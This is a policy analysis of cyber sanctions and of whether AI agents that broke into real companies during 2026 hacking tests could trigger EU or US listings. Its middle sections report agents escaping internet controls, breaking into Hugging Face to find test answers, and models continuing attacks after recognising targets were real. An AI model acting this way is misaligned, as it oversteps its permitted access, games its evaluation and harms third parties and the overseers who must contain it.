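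RUSI and Rusinova and Martynova's *Israel Law Review* study both found little sign of coercion. They differ more about constraint, which RUSI sees in Iran and North Korea. This may be partly because RUSI considered sanctions together with seizures and other measures, while the *Israel Law Review* study concentrated on whether the listed people had foreign assets to lose. RUSI is probably right that sanctions can add to a wider campaign, but its evidence doesn't show how much they add.

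### Whether signals are worth sending

If sanctions rarely coerce states, much of the case for listing military hackers depends on the value of sanctions as signals. Supporters argue that the law on state hacking is unsettled, and that governments can develop it by saying which attacks they will punish. *Unilateral Cyber Sanctions and Global Cybersecurity Law-Making* (Vásquez Callo-Müller and Bogdanova, 2022) describes cyber sanctions as a way to define and flag unacceptable behaviour.

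Other governments have followed to some extent. Australia passed a cyber sanctions law in December 2021, after the United States, the EU and Britain. Australia listed North Koreans involved in the IT worker scheme a week before the American listings of October 2026. Countries such as Albania have aligned with the EU's list.

RUSI also points to governments that have become more willing to make accusations. In 2025 France publicly blamed the GRU for cyberattacks for the first time, Czechia blamed a Chinese group and Singapore accused hackers whom RUSI links to China. But these were accusations rather than sanctions, and the three governments may have acted because hackers attacked them. They might have done so even if nobody had ever imposed cyber sanctions. Most of the countries that have adopted or joined cyber sanctions were already close to the United States or the EU. It would be stronger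 evidence if countries such as India or Brazil adopted or joined them too.

China's 2015 promise did spread. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, China, India and Brazil, agreed that states should not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies. But the norm came from a threat and a negotiation rather than a listing, and China later went back to stealing secrets despite having endorsed it.

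Listings may have more effect on suppliers. Banks and hosting companies can lose money or face prosecution if they ignore a listing, so they have reason to act on it even if they disagree with the accusation. The American bank that planned to give up its role on NSO's debt went further than the law required. But Aeza kept much of its network connected through a German company after the American listing, so suppliers don't always withdraw. It makes sense to count a supplier's withdrawal only as a constraint on the attacker. Otherwise, supporters of sanctions could count it a second time as a successful signal.

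Critics reply that repeated listings can lead other governments to conclude that hacking carries little risk, for example if Russia attacks again after another round of asset freezes on people with no assets. Biersteker and van Bergeijk make the related point that threats lose credibility if the measures that follow don't hurt. After the SolarWinds hack, President-elect Biden's team called for a response that went "beyond sanctions", which suggests that it saw the problem too.

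Supporters can answer that people still steal, yet nobody concludes that laws against theft are pointless. A listing can also stigmatise someone who feels no shame. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite people listed for financing terrorism who thought their cause was just but whose neighbours began to avoid them. Stigma may influence a contractor who wants foreign clients, but it is less likely to influence a GRU officer whose colleagues regard the listing as an honour.

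The defence of signalling has another weakness. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that sanctions communicate a norm better than a diplomatic protest because they also cost the government that imposes them, which shows that it is serious. Banning exports to a major customer has such a cost, but freezing the assets of a Russian officer who has none in the sanctioning country costs its government almost nothing, so it may not be much more convincing than a protest. Washington reportedly dropped its plan to sanction China's intelligence ministry in order to protect a trade truce, which gave other countries a clearer indication of how much economic loss it would accept.

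Better data could settle part of the argument between critics and supporters of cyber sanctions. RUSI wants governments to monitor whether listings freeze assets or lead companies to withdraw services. The United States already has some of this information because American banks must report the property they block. OFAC publishes yearly totals for assets linked to terrorist groups, and similar totals for hackers would show how often a cyber listing freezes anything. To find out whether suppliers withdrew, governments would also have to ask hosting companies and exchanges which customers they had dropped, and when.

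## Whether harm done by runaway AI agents meets the legal tests

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. None of the companies intended this. Cyber sanctions have so far targeted people accused of deliberately attacking someone or working with attackers, so it is unclear whether the law covers such accidents.

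### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, on 8 July the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

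The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its network. In its timeline of about 17,600 actions, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), wrote for the training institute SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure during the clean-up. Its staff could not tell leftover test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder.

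OpenAI (2026) said the agents also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's technical report says the agents entered only a container, an isolated workspace, belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, but The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* reported that they broke into Modal itself.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI discovered they had taken control of an internal system. The company took the system offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the agents got out.

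Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, and it said so publicly the next day. Fortune (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

### The other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three sets of intrusions, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target and said that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left it connected to the internet.

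- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

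Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta and Google had also used Irregular. After The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported the incident in August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had entered another company's systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said that the cause was the one Anthropic had already disclosed and that there was no "sandbox escape", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

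Google's Gemini entered three companies' servers in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The public learned of it only in September, from *The Wall Street Journal*.

A British government body, the AI Security Institute, also had an incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

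### How governments responded

Hugging Face went to the police, and OpenAI informed the FBI. The EU opened talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a British regulator said it was monitoring developments. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

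None of these responses involved sanctions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would take no legal action for now but that US law needed to change, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

### Two cases under the EU and US tests

The first case is the Hugging Face intrusion, because it is the best documented of these incidents and probably did the most damage. The second is hypothetical and starts from a question Schneier asked about the first: what if the model had been Chinese?

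Suppose a developer in Shenzhen is testing a large group of agents when they get onto the internet by accident. Over the next nine days the agents break into hospital booking systems in Germany and Spain and a payments company in Ohio. The hospitals cancel 3,000 appointments and the payments company loses $40 million. The developer's engineers see warnings on the second day but let the test run for another week.

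**Unauthorised access** is easy to show in both cases, because none of the victims gave permission. It shouldn't matter that software made each decision. WannaCry also spread between computers without anyone directing each step, although its makers had designed it to spread.

**The seriousness of the effect** is harder to show for Hugging Face. The Council could point to the stolen code and credentials and the cost of rebuilding much of the network. But the agents were looking for test answers, hit few organisations and disrupted no essential service. The EU's 2019 decision also requires that an attack threaten the EU or a member state, and gives attacks on health, banking and digital infrastructure as examples. Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris, so the Council might have to use its power to respond to attacks on non-EU countries.

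The United States would most naturally rely on unauthorised access as its ground, but the access must still pose a significant threat to security, foreign policy or the economy. One search for test answers may not qualify, although OFAC could argue that it does because Hugging Face supplies models to so many other companies. The hypothetical outbreak would meet both governments' tests much more easily, since it led to cancelled hospital appointments in two member states and cost an American company millions.

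The **external origin** test can give different results under the two regimes. As far as is known, the Hugging Face intrusion began on an American company's systems and nobody abroad directed it, so it is external for the EU but domestic for the United States. An outbreak that began in Shenzhen would be external for both.

**Responsibility** is fairly easy to assign when one company builds the model, designs the test and runs it, as OpenAI did. It is harder to assign when companies divide the work. Anthropic wrote the instructions for its tests, while Irregular built the environment with the open connection. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, but it was talking about engineering, and a government would still have to decide which company to blame.

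The table gives the likely results, including for intent and foreign status, which need more explanation.

| Test | Hugging Face: EU | Hugging Face: US | Foreign outbreak: EU | Foreign outbreak: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised access** | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| **Serious enough** | Arguable | Arguable | Met | Met |
| **External origin** | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| **Someone responsible** | Probably OpenAI | Probably OpenAI | The developer, for its own test | The developer, for its own test |
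| **Intent** | Doubtful | Probably not needed | Arguable, because of the ignored warnings | Probably not needed |
| **Foreign target** | Not needed | Not met | Not needed | Met |
| **Could the developer be listed?** | Possibly, on a weak case | No | Probably | Yes |

### Whether carelessness can be an omission

The EU can list anyone who facilitates an attack "by action or omission". On a broad reading, that covers a developer who starts a dangerous test and fails to supervise it. OpenAI's staff, for example, twice had the chance to keep the test switched off.

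The objection is that facilitating usually means making it easier for someone else to do something, and an AI agent isn't legally a person, so OpenAI had nobody to facilitate. A court would probably also require that the developer knew of the danger, or had good reason to know, because otherwise every maker of a faulty product could be exposed to sanctions.

If so, ordinary carelessness wouldn't be enough, but ignoring a specific warning might be. OpenAI would then be more exposed than Anthropic, because some OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks before the attack, although the company says the people leading the July response did not understand its significance. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July, so the case against Anthropic would depend on its failure to check.

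Companies will find it harder to claim surprise the next time this happens. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that proving a company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was discussing civil lawsuits, but the Council could use the same argument to justify a listing.

### Whether anyone has to intend the harm

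On the simplest reading, the American order does not require intent, either in its original "purpose or effect" wording or in its current version. The order explicitly requires knowledge for stolen trade secrets, which suggests that the drafters included a mental element where they wanted one.

On a narrower reading, someone must intend the activity, but not necessarily the harm. NotPetya's makers released the malware deliberately, though they may not have meant to hurt Maersk. OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter anyone's network. The order's title also refers to "malicious" activities, which is a poor description of an accident.

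Schneier asked how the Hugging Face attack differed from the Morris worm, an experiment that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. The difference is probably intent. An American appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction in 1991 because he had meant to get into other people's computers without permission, even if the damage was accidental. OpenAI's staff had intended neither the unauthorized access nor the damage.

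This matters a great deal in criminal law, which assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* Calo thinks a prosecutor would have to prove at least recklessness. But OFAC doesn't have to prove a crime, and American courts give it a lot of leeway. If it listed the Shenzhen developer on the broader reading, the listing would probably survive a court challenge.

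The EU would have more trouble because the preamble to its decision says sanctions should focus on attacks "wilfully carried out". A preamble guides how judges read a law but doesn't add a separate condition, so the Council could argue that the definition of a cyberattack, which doesn't mention intent, should decide the matter. The developer would reply that an accident is the clearest example of what the preamble was meant to exclude.

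The Council might try to rely on the agents' own reasoning instead. In records published in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and "risky", but still gave reaching the goal as a reason to continue. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it found "recklessness" in the models and a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet, it usually carried on until the evidence was unmistakable.

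These findings describe how the models behaved and don't establish what any person at Anthropic wanted. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that courts were unlikely to be ready to find a guilty state of mind in something that isn't human. The Council would have a stronger case with evidence about people, such as the engineers in Shenzhen who saw the warnings and left the agents running. From that point, the developer was at least choosing to take the risk.

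### American developers

OFAC could not list OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, even if it proved the company had been reckless, because the activity apparently began in the United States and the order has covered only a "foreign person" since June 2025. If an American developer's subsidiary registered in another country had run the test there, OFAC could perhaps list the subsidiary, which might count as foreign.

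This limit is defensible because an asset freeze without a trial is a severe measure to use against a government's own citizens, who are within reach of its courts and regulators. The US government also has other tools, such as export controls. In June 2026 the Trump administration used these to stop Anthropic distributing two models after someone reportedly got round one model's safeguards, according to another Fortune article (2026).

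But those tools may not cover an accident during testing. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear answer under existing American law, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers. As things stand, a Chinese company could lose access to its American assets over an accident for which an American company might face no penalty.

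The EU's text has no such limit, and a developer in San Francisco is as foreign to the EU as one in Shenzhen. One argument for treating them alike is that a German hospital suffers the same harm wherever the agents come from.

The best argument against listing an American developer is that the EU has easier ways to deal with one. OpenAI and Anthropic do business in Europe, are already talking to EU officials and are subject to the EU's AI rules. European companies also rely on their products, and until that changes, the EU's 27 governments are unlikely to agree to ban payments to an American developer. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls for the EU to reduce its dependence on American models.

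### Tracing agents to a model, a developer and an operator

Before listing anyone, a government would have to work out which model the agents used, who developed it and who was running it. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but at first couldn't answer any of these questions. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it didn't know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

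Records from both companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The investigators identified the operator first, and the operator's records showed which models were involved. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but OpenAI's cooperation made the attribution much faster and more certain. A developer that expected sanctions might have deleted the files. Some of Anthropic's victims would have had nothing to investigate, because they didn't know anyone had broken in.

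AI agents leave some evidence that human hackers usually don't. Their notes and recorded reasoning can reveal their goal, which is how Hugging Face worked out that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. HiddenLayer, a security company, has published an analysis of material the agents left behind over part of one day. But SANS warns that agents also unintentionally produce false evidence, including test code that looks like a real attacker's tools. A human attacker could also plant misleading notes.

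Attribution gets harder as the operator moves further from the developer:

- **The developer runs its own agents.** Its internal records can connect the agents, the model and the staff who started the test, as they did at OpenAI.
- **A customer runs agents through the developer's service.** The developer's logs may identify an account, but the customer could have opened it with a false name or stolen it.
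- **A stranger runs a downloaded copy.** The developer may have no record of it. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Z.ai wouldn't have had logs of that work, and it wouldn't have logs of an attack run the same way.
- **A stranger modifies the copy first.** Retraining can change the habits that might have helped investigators recognise the model. Even if they recognise it, they have learned who made the original, but not who altered it or ran it.

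When an agent runs on a downloaded copy of a model, investigators first lose the link between the run and its operator. They would have to rely on the evidence they use against ordinary hackers, such as server rentals, payments and email accounts. Identifying a foreign developer wouldn't make its government responsible, because a state is responsible for private conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own.

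If strangers kept running copies of the Shenzhen agents after the developer had shut down its test, a government would need separate evidence against each stranger. WannaCry is a precedent against listing the developer for what the strangers did, even if the developer is the only party the government can identify. The EU listed the North Korean company it accused of supporting the attack, but not the NSA, whose stolen technique the malware used.

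## Choosing targets after an AI agent outbreak

If the Shenzhen developer's agents spread through German and Spanish hospitals and a payments company in Ohio, the EU could probably list the developer and OFAC almost certainly could. That doesn't mean they should, because a listing might not stop the agents and a different target might be more useful.

Governments have no direct precedent for choosing sanctions targets after an AI agent outbreak. The United States has used or threatened sanctions and export controls against several AI companies since 2025, but its reasons were theft and national security. None of these cases involved agents that had escaped their developer's control.

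### Sanctions and threats against AI companies

In 2025 a committee of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to the Entity List as a security risk, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. That year a senior State Department official said DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. But in June 2026 Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that the administration had still not listed the companies because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes experts who called the delay "a positive signal".

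American officials were also accusing Chinese companies of theft by distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper models. In April 2026 the White House said that organisations based mainly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale without permission. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that a House committee advanced the same week. The bill would require a public list of the companies responsible and would allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets.

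In July the administration accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that had released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the Chinese companies, "we have the ability to sanction them", according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that he also threatened to use the Entity List. The administration had earlier considered listing Chinese developers over the risks of open-weight models, but it does not seem to have done so. That would have been the closest thing to a safety listing.

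China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and were a double standard, since American companies had distilled Chinese models too. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that everyone does it. The ministry also threatened countermeasures and said that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

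The United States froze assets in October over a more conventional theft. In January a jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. On 19 October Washington sanctioned Ding's startup Shanghai Zhisuan and the incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the other three targets were linked to MiraclePlus. Two of them are MiraclePlus investment funds, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

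The sanctions relied on U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which took effect in January 2023 and covers "significant theft of trade secrets". The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The State Department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly" taken part in or benefited from theft. That standard would exclude most accidents, though it might cover a developer that knowingly kept and used trade secrets its runaway agents had brought back.

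Chinese companies need a licence to import the most advanced American chips, but they could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before sending such chips to any data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions themselves.

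Four days later the Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users but does not accuse them of having done so. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026), these were the first additions since October 2025, so the department had still not added DeepSeek or Moonshot.

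Chinese developers may depend on this computing power more than Chinese hacking contractors depend on anything Western. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to computers abroad. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was already late with its next large model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

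The Moonshot figure is only a forecast, made a week after the new rule took effect, of what might happen if every overseas data centre turned Moonshot away. Listing Moonshot alone could have less effect if the company rented computers through someone else. Slower releases would not necessarily be safer, because a developer short of computing power might cut back on testing.

### Comparing the targets

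| Target | What a listing could achieve | Closest earlier case | What it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Make it contain its agents and help the victims | NSO Group | Safety updates and cooperation with investigators |
| **Operator** | Make others refuse to work with it | LockBit's administrator; Chinese state hackers | Little, if the government has the right name |
| **Hosts and payment services** | Cut the agents off from servers and money | Aeza and Megaspeed | Services for innocent customers |
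| **Officials who shelter them** | Attach a personal cost to refusing to investigate | North Korean officials after the Sony hack | Contact with people who could order a shutdown |
| **The state** | Make it act against companies on its territory | The 2015 threat to China | Trade and safety talks |

**Hosts** matter most while the agents are still running, because they can turn off the servers. Others may react quickly to a listing. Within a day of the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia was advising its data centres not to host or serve the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). But Aeza, the Russian hosting company, started moving its internet addresses to a new firm on its first day under sanctions.

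An outbreak could resemble either case. Agents built on a very large model need scarce, expensive chips, and few data centres have enough of them. Agents that run on ordinary servers, or that use a developer's service through stolen accounts, could move as easily as Aeza did.

Many hosts would also be victims. OpenAI's agents used accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face intrusion, and freezing a company's assets because a customer's password was compromised would make no sense. A government could first warn the host and ask it to disconnect the agents, then sanction it only if it refused. The refusal would also strengthen the EU's argument that the host had facilitated the attack by omission.

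Payment services could help in a similar way if the agents were paying for their own servers. An exchange or stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet once someone identifies it. Freezing wallets would not stop agents running on hijacked computers, because they don't pay to use them.

Action against hosts can hurt a whole industry. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders began reassessing the risks after the November restrictions.

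**The operator** is the most familiar target if it released the agents deliberately. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced the listing of Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker accused of involvement in the break-in at the Treasury. Listings like this have not visibly stopped Chinese espionage. A criminal who used agents to steal money would have more to lose from a listing, because exchanges and partners would have reason to stay away. But investigators might never identify someone who downloaded a model and ran it on rented servers.

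**The developer** is usually easier to identify than a stranger running a copy, and it may have customers, investors and a need for foreign chips. NSO's default suggests a listing can hurt such a company badly. The developer can also do things nobody else can, such as closing the accounts the agents use or explaining how the model behaves, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

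A freeze would also affect the developer's customers. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions, but warns that they would disrupt payments and hosting and raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. After an outbreak, those companies would need the developer's help more than usual. Investigators would need it too, since OpenAI's own records did much to show whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

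This is a good reason to keep the developer off the sanctions list while it cooperates. If it deletes its records or refuses to stop the test, the government loses much less by listing it.

**Officials** who protect a developer or host are poor targets for an asset freeze unless they have money abroad. After the Sony hack, the United States could sanction North Korean officials for the posts they held, but its general cyber order and the EU's rules require a closer connection to an attack. An official who refuses to investigate may also be the only person who can order a data centre to shut down, so sanctioning that official makes more sense after the emergency, when the sanctioning government has little cooperation left to lose.

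**The state** could act against all the other targets at once, so pressure on it might achieve the most. The American threat of sanctions probably helped bring about China's 2015 promise on commercial hacking. The November chip rule contains a newer threat of this kind. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status in the American export system.

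Such pressure should work better on a country that wants American chips and has little to withhold. Malaysia, for example, reacted within a day, but China can withhold rare earths. A broad trade measure would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the agents, and would be hard to justify if the country's government had learned of the outbreak when everyone else did.

While the agents are still active, it therefore makes sense to first ask hosts and the developer for help, then sanction those that refuse. An operator who meant harm can be sanctioned as soon as the evidence is good enough.

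### Why a developer might keep quiet

A government can ask a developer for help only if it knows whose agents are involved. Anthropic found its 2026 intrusions by searching its own records, and the victims it reached had noticed nothing. A company in that position could stay silent and hope nobody found out.

Consider a developer that has just discovered its agents in other people's systems. If it reports them, it faces a penalty, D. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance, q, that investigators will identify it anyway, and it then faces the full sanction, S. On these terms alone, the developer should report only if

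D < qS

As an invented example, suppose the full sanction would cause the developer a loss of 100 units and the chance of identification is 0.3. The average loss from keeping quiet is then 0.3 × 100 = 30 units, so the developer reports only if D is below 30.

Cyber sanctions often come years after the attack, and most companies care less about a loss in three years than a loss today. If the developer discounts future losses at 20% a year, a sanction of 100 in three years counts as 100 ÷ 1.2³, or about 58, today. Multiplying by 0.3 gives about 17, compared with 30 if the sanction were immediate. The delay therefore reduces the largest penalty the developer would accept for reporting by more than 40%.

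The table shows what happens when other things change.

| Illustrative case | Developer reports if D is below about |
|---|---|
| Sanction imposed at once | 30 |
| Sanction three years late | 17 |
| Three years late, with a 50% chance that a trade deal prevents it | 9 |
| Three years late, with an extra penalty of 50 for concealment | 26 |
| Three years late, with q raised from 0.3 to 0.6 | 35 |

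Better investigation helps most in these examples, which is a reason to fund logs and forensic work as well as sanctions. The trade-deal example reflects a real problem, since the US government reportedly dropped its plan to sanction China's intelligence ministry during a trade truce. A Chinese developer could hope for the same treatment.

The model leaves out a lot. Reporting might expose the developer to lawsuits, criminal charges or punishment by its own government, which makes silence more attractive, but reporting early could also limit the damage and bring in outside help. The chance of identification changes over time, since the agents may spread and an employee may talk. Some managers would report because they thought it was right, and some companies wouldn't report because they hadn't noticed their agents were loose.

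The model also starts after the agents have escaped, so it leaves out how penalties affect the care companies take in testing. Suppose better containment costs the developer 2 and reduces the chance of an outbreak by 10 percentage points. It is worth buying only if an outbreak would cost the developer more than 20.

If the sanction comes three years late and concealment carries no extra penalty, the government cannot get the developer both to pay for containment and to report an outbreak. The developer expects to lose 17 if it keeps quiet, so it reports only if D is below 17, and it doesn't pay for containment either way. An extra penalty of 50 for concealment solves the problem in this example. The government can then set D at 25, which is high enough to make containment worthwhile and low enough to make reporting the better choice.

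### Designing the sanctions

Leniency for prompt reporting would work only if the government announced the terms in advance. For instance, the terms could let a developer avoid a sanctions listing if it told victims and the authorities within a few days, stopped the agents and handed over its records. The developer might still have to pay for the clean-up.

The events of 2026 show how hard it would be to define "prompt" disclosure. OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier. If the deadline runs from the first warning, OpenAI missed it by weeks. But starting it only when a company confirms that its agents harmed someone would give companies a reason not to investigate thoroughly. A reasonable compromise would be to count from when staff learn that agents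 have reached outside systems without permission, whether or not they know of any damage.

The main sanctioning governments would also need to agree on the same terms for leniency. A single EU member could promise to veto an EU listing, because the Council needs unanimity, but it couldn't stop OFAC or the British Foreign Office from acting. If a developer reported to the German government and then had its American assets frozen, other developers would be discouraged from reporting.

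**Penalties for concealment** would target choices people made after the accident, such as deleting logs or lying to a victim. This avoids some of the difficulty of showing that anyone intended the original intrusion. None of the three cyber regimes makes concealment a separate ground for listing, so a government would still have to show that the outbreak met the regime's existing test. It could then treat concealment as the reason to list a company it would otherwise not list.

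Such a policy could punish honest companies that find old incidents. In August Anthropic discovered an intrusion from January, and it would be unfair to treat those seven months as concealment. A company that kept no logs deserves less sympathy, because otherwise the easiest defence would be to record nothing. The government could make adequate logs a condition of leniency.

**Conditions for delisting** would give a listed developer a reason to change. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that the United States gains leverage from its freedom to choose whether to impose sanctions, because it can hold back if a company offers commitments that outsiders can verify. That makes sense before a listing, but afterward too much freedom reduces leverage, because a developer that might stay on the list whatever it does has little reason to comply.

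The conditions for lifting sanctions should be specific enough for an outsider to check. The developer might have to shut down every run involved in the outbreak, give victims the records they need and pass an independent test of its containment. OFAC's removal of three Intellexa executives from its sanctions list is a poor model, because OFAC never explained what they had done to separate themselves from the company.

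Verification would be difficult in China. Beijing might bar foreign inspectors from a developer's offices or stop the company from sending its records abroad. It might be more willing to accept inspectors from a third country. If nobody could inspect the company, the sanctioning government would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as a year without another incident. That might only mean the developer had been lucky or had hidden an incident.

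**Licences** would have to keep safety updates available. When OFAC listed MiraclePlus, it issued two general licences the same day. One carried over permissions from OFAC's cyber sanctions rules. The other let people wind down certain dealings with the listed companies until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

Three months may be enough to end an investment, but people may use an AI model for years. An American hospital might break the law by accepting a free security patch from a sanctioned developer. The EU's ban is narrower, so a German hospital could install the patch but not pay for it.

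A better licence could allow new sales and investments for only three months, but allow security patches, warnings about flaws and technical help for victims for as long as people used the model. OFAC should issue it on the day of the listing. When the United States listed the FSB in December 2016, it did not fix the resulting problem with encryption paperwork until February 2017.

 

Keeping the updates is also risky. American officials banned Kaspersky's software partly because they feared that the Russian government could order the company to misuse its automatic updates. A listed AI developer's updates could raise a similar fear, especially if the developer had already hidden an outbreak. An independent laboratory could check each patch before customers installed it, although that would delay urgent fixes.

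### Sanctions and US-China safety talks

Sanctions could damage the cooperation that an outbreak would require. If agents were running in a Shenzhen data centre, the quickest way to stop them would probably be to call someone in China with the power to shut it down. That is easier if officials already know each other. In July, as Washington was threatening Moonshot, *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* reported that the US and China were preparing for AI talks in September.

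The Chinese statements don't show that threats make talks impossible. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over Moonshot, but in the same statement it called for more dialogue on AI. In October it called the MiraclePlus sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they were. Threats could still do less visible damage, such as making Chinese developers less willing to tell foreigners about accidents.

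Outside testing could suffer as well. In July, British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it far less capable at hacking than other leading models. The same month, the Chinese government was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's top models. Such limits, which may have been meant to protect Chinese technology, would make this kind of testing harder.

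The argument for penalties is that developers won't pay for containment out of goodwill. A developer that skimps on it saves time and money, while hospitals in other countries bear much of the cost of an outbreak. Those hospitals would struggle to collect damages from a company in Shenzhen. Talks would change this only if they led each government to enforce rules on its own developers, which would make foreign sanctions much less necessary.

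If Washington listed a Chinese developer for a similar accident, China could also fairly complain of a double standard, because no government sanctioned the American developers for their 2026 intrusions. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted to hold back a competitor. The threats over distillation make that suspicion more likely, because the same officials would be using the same lists.

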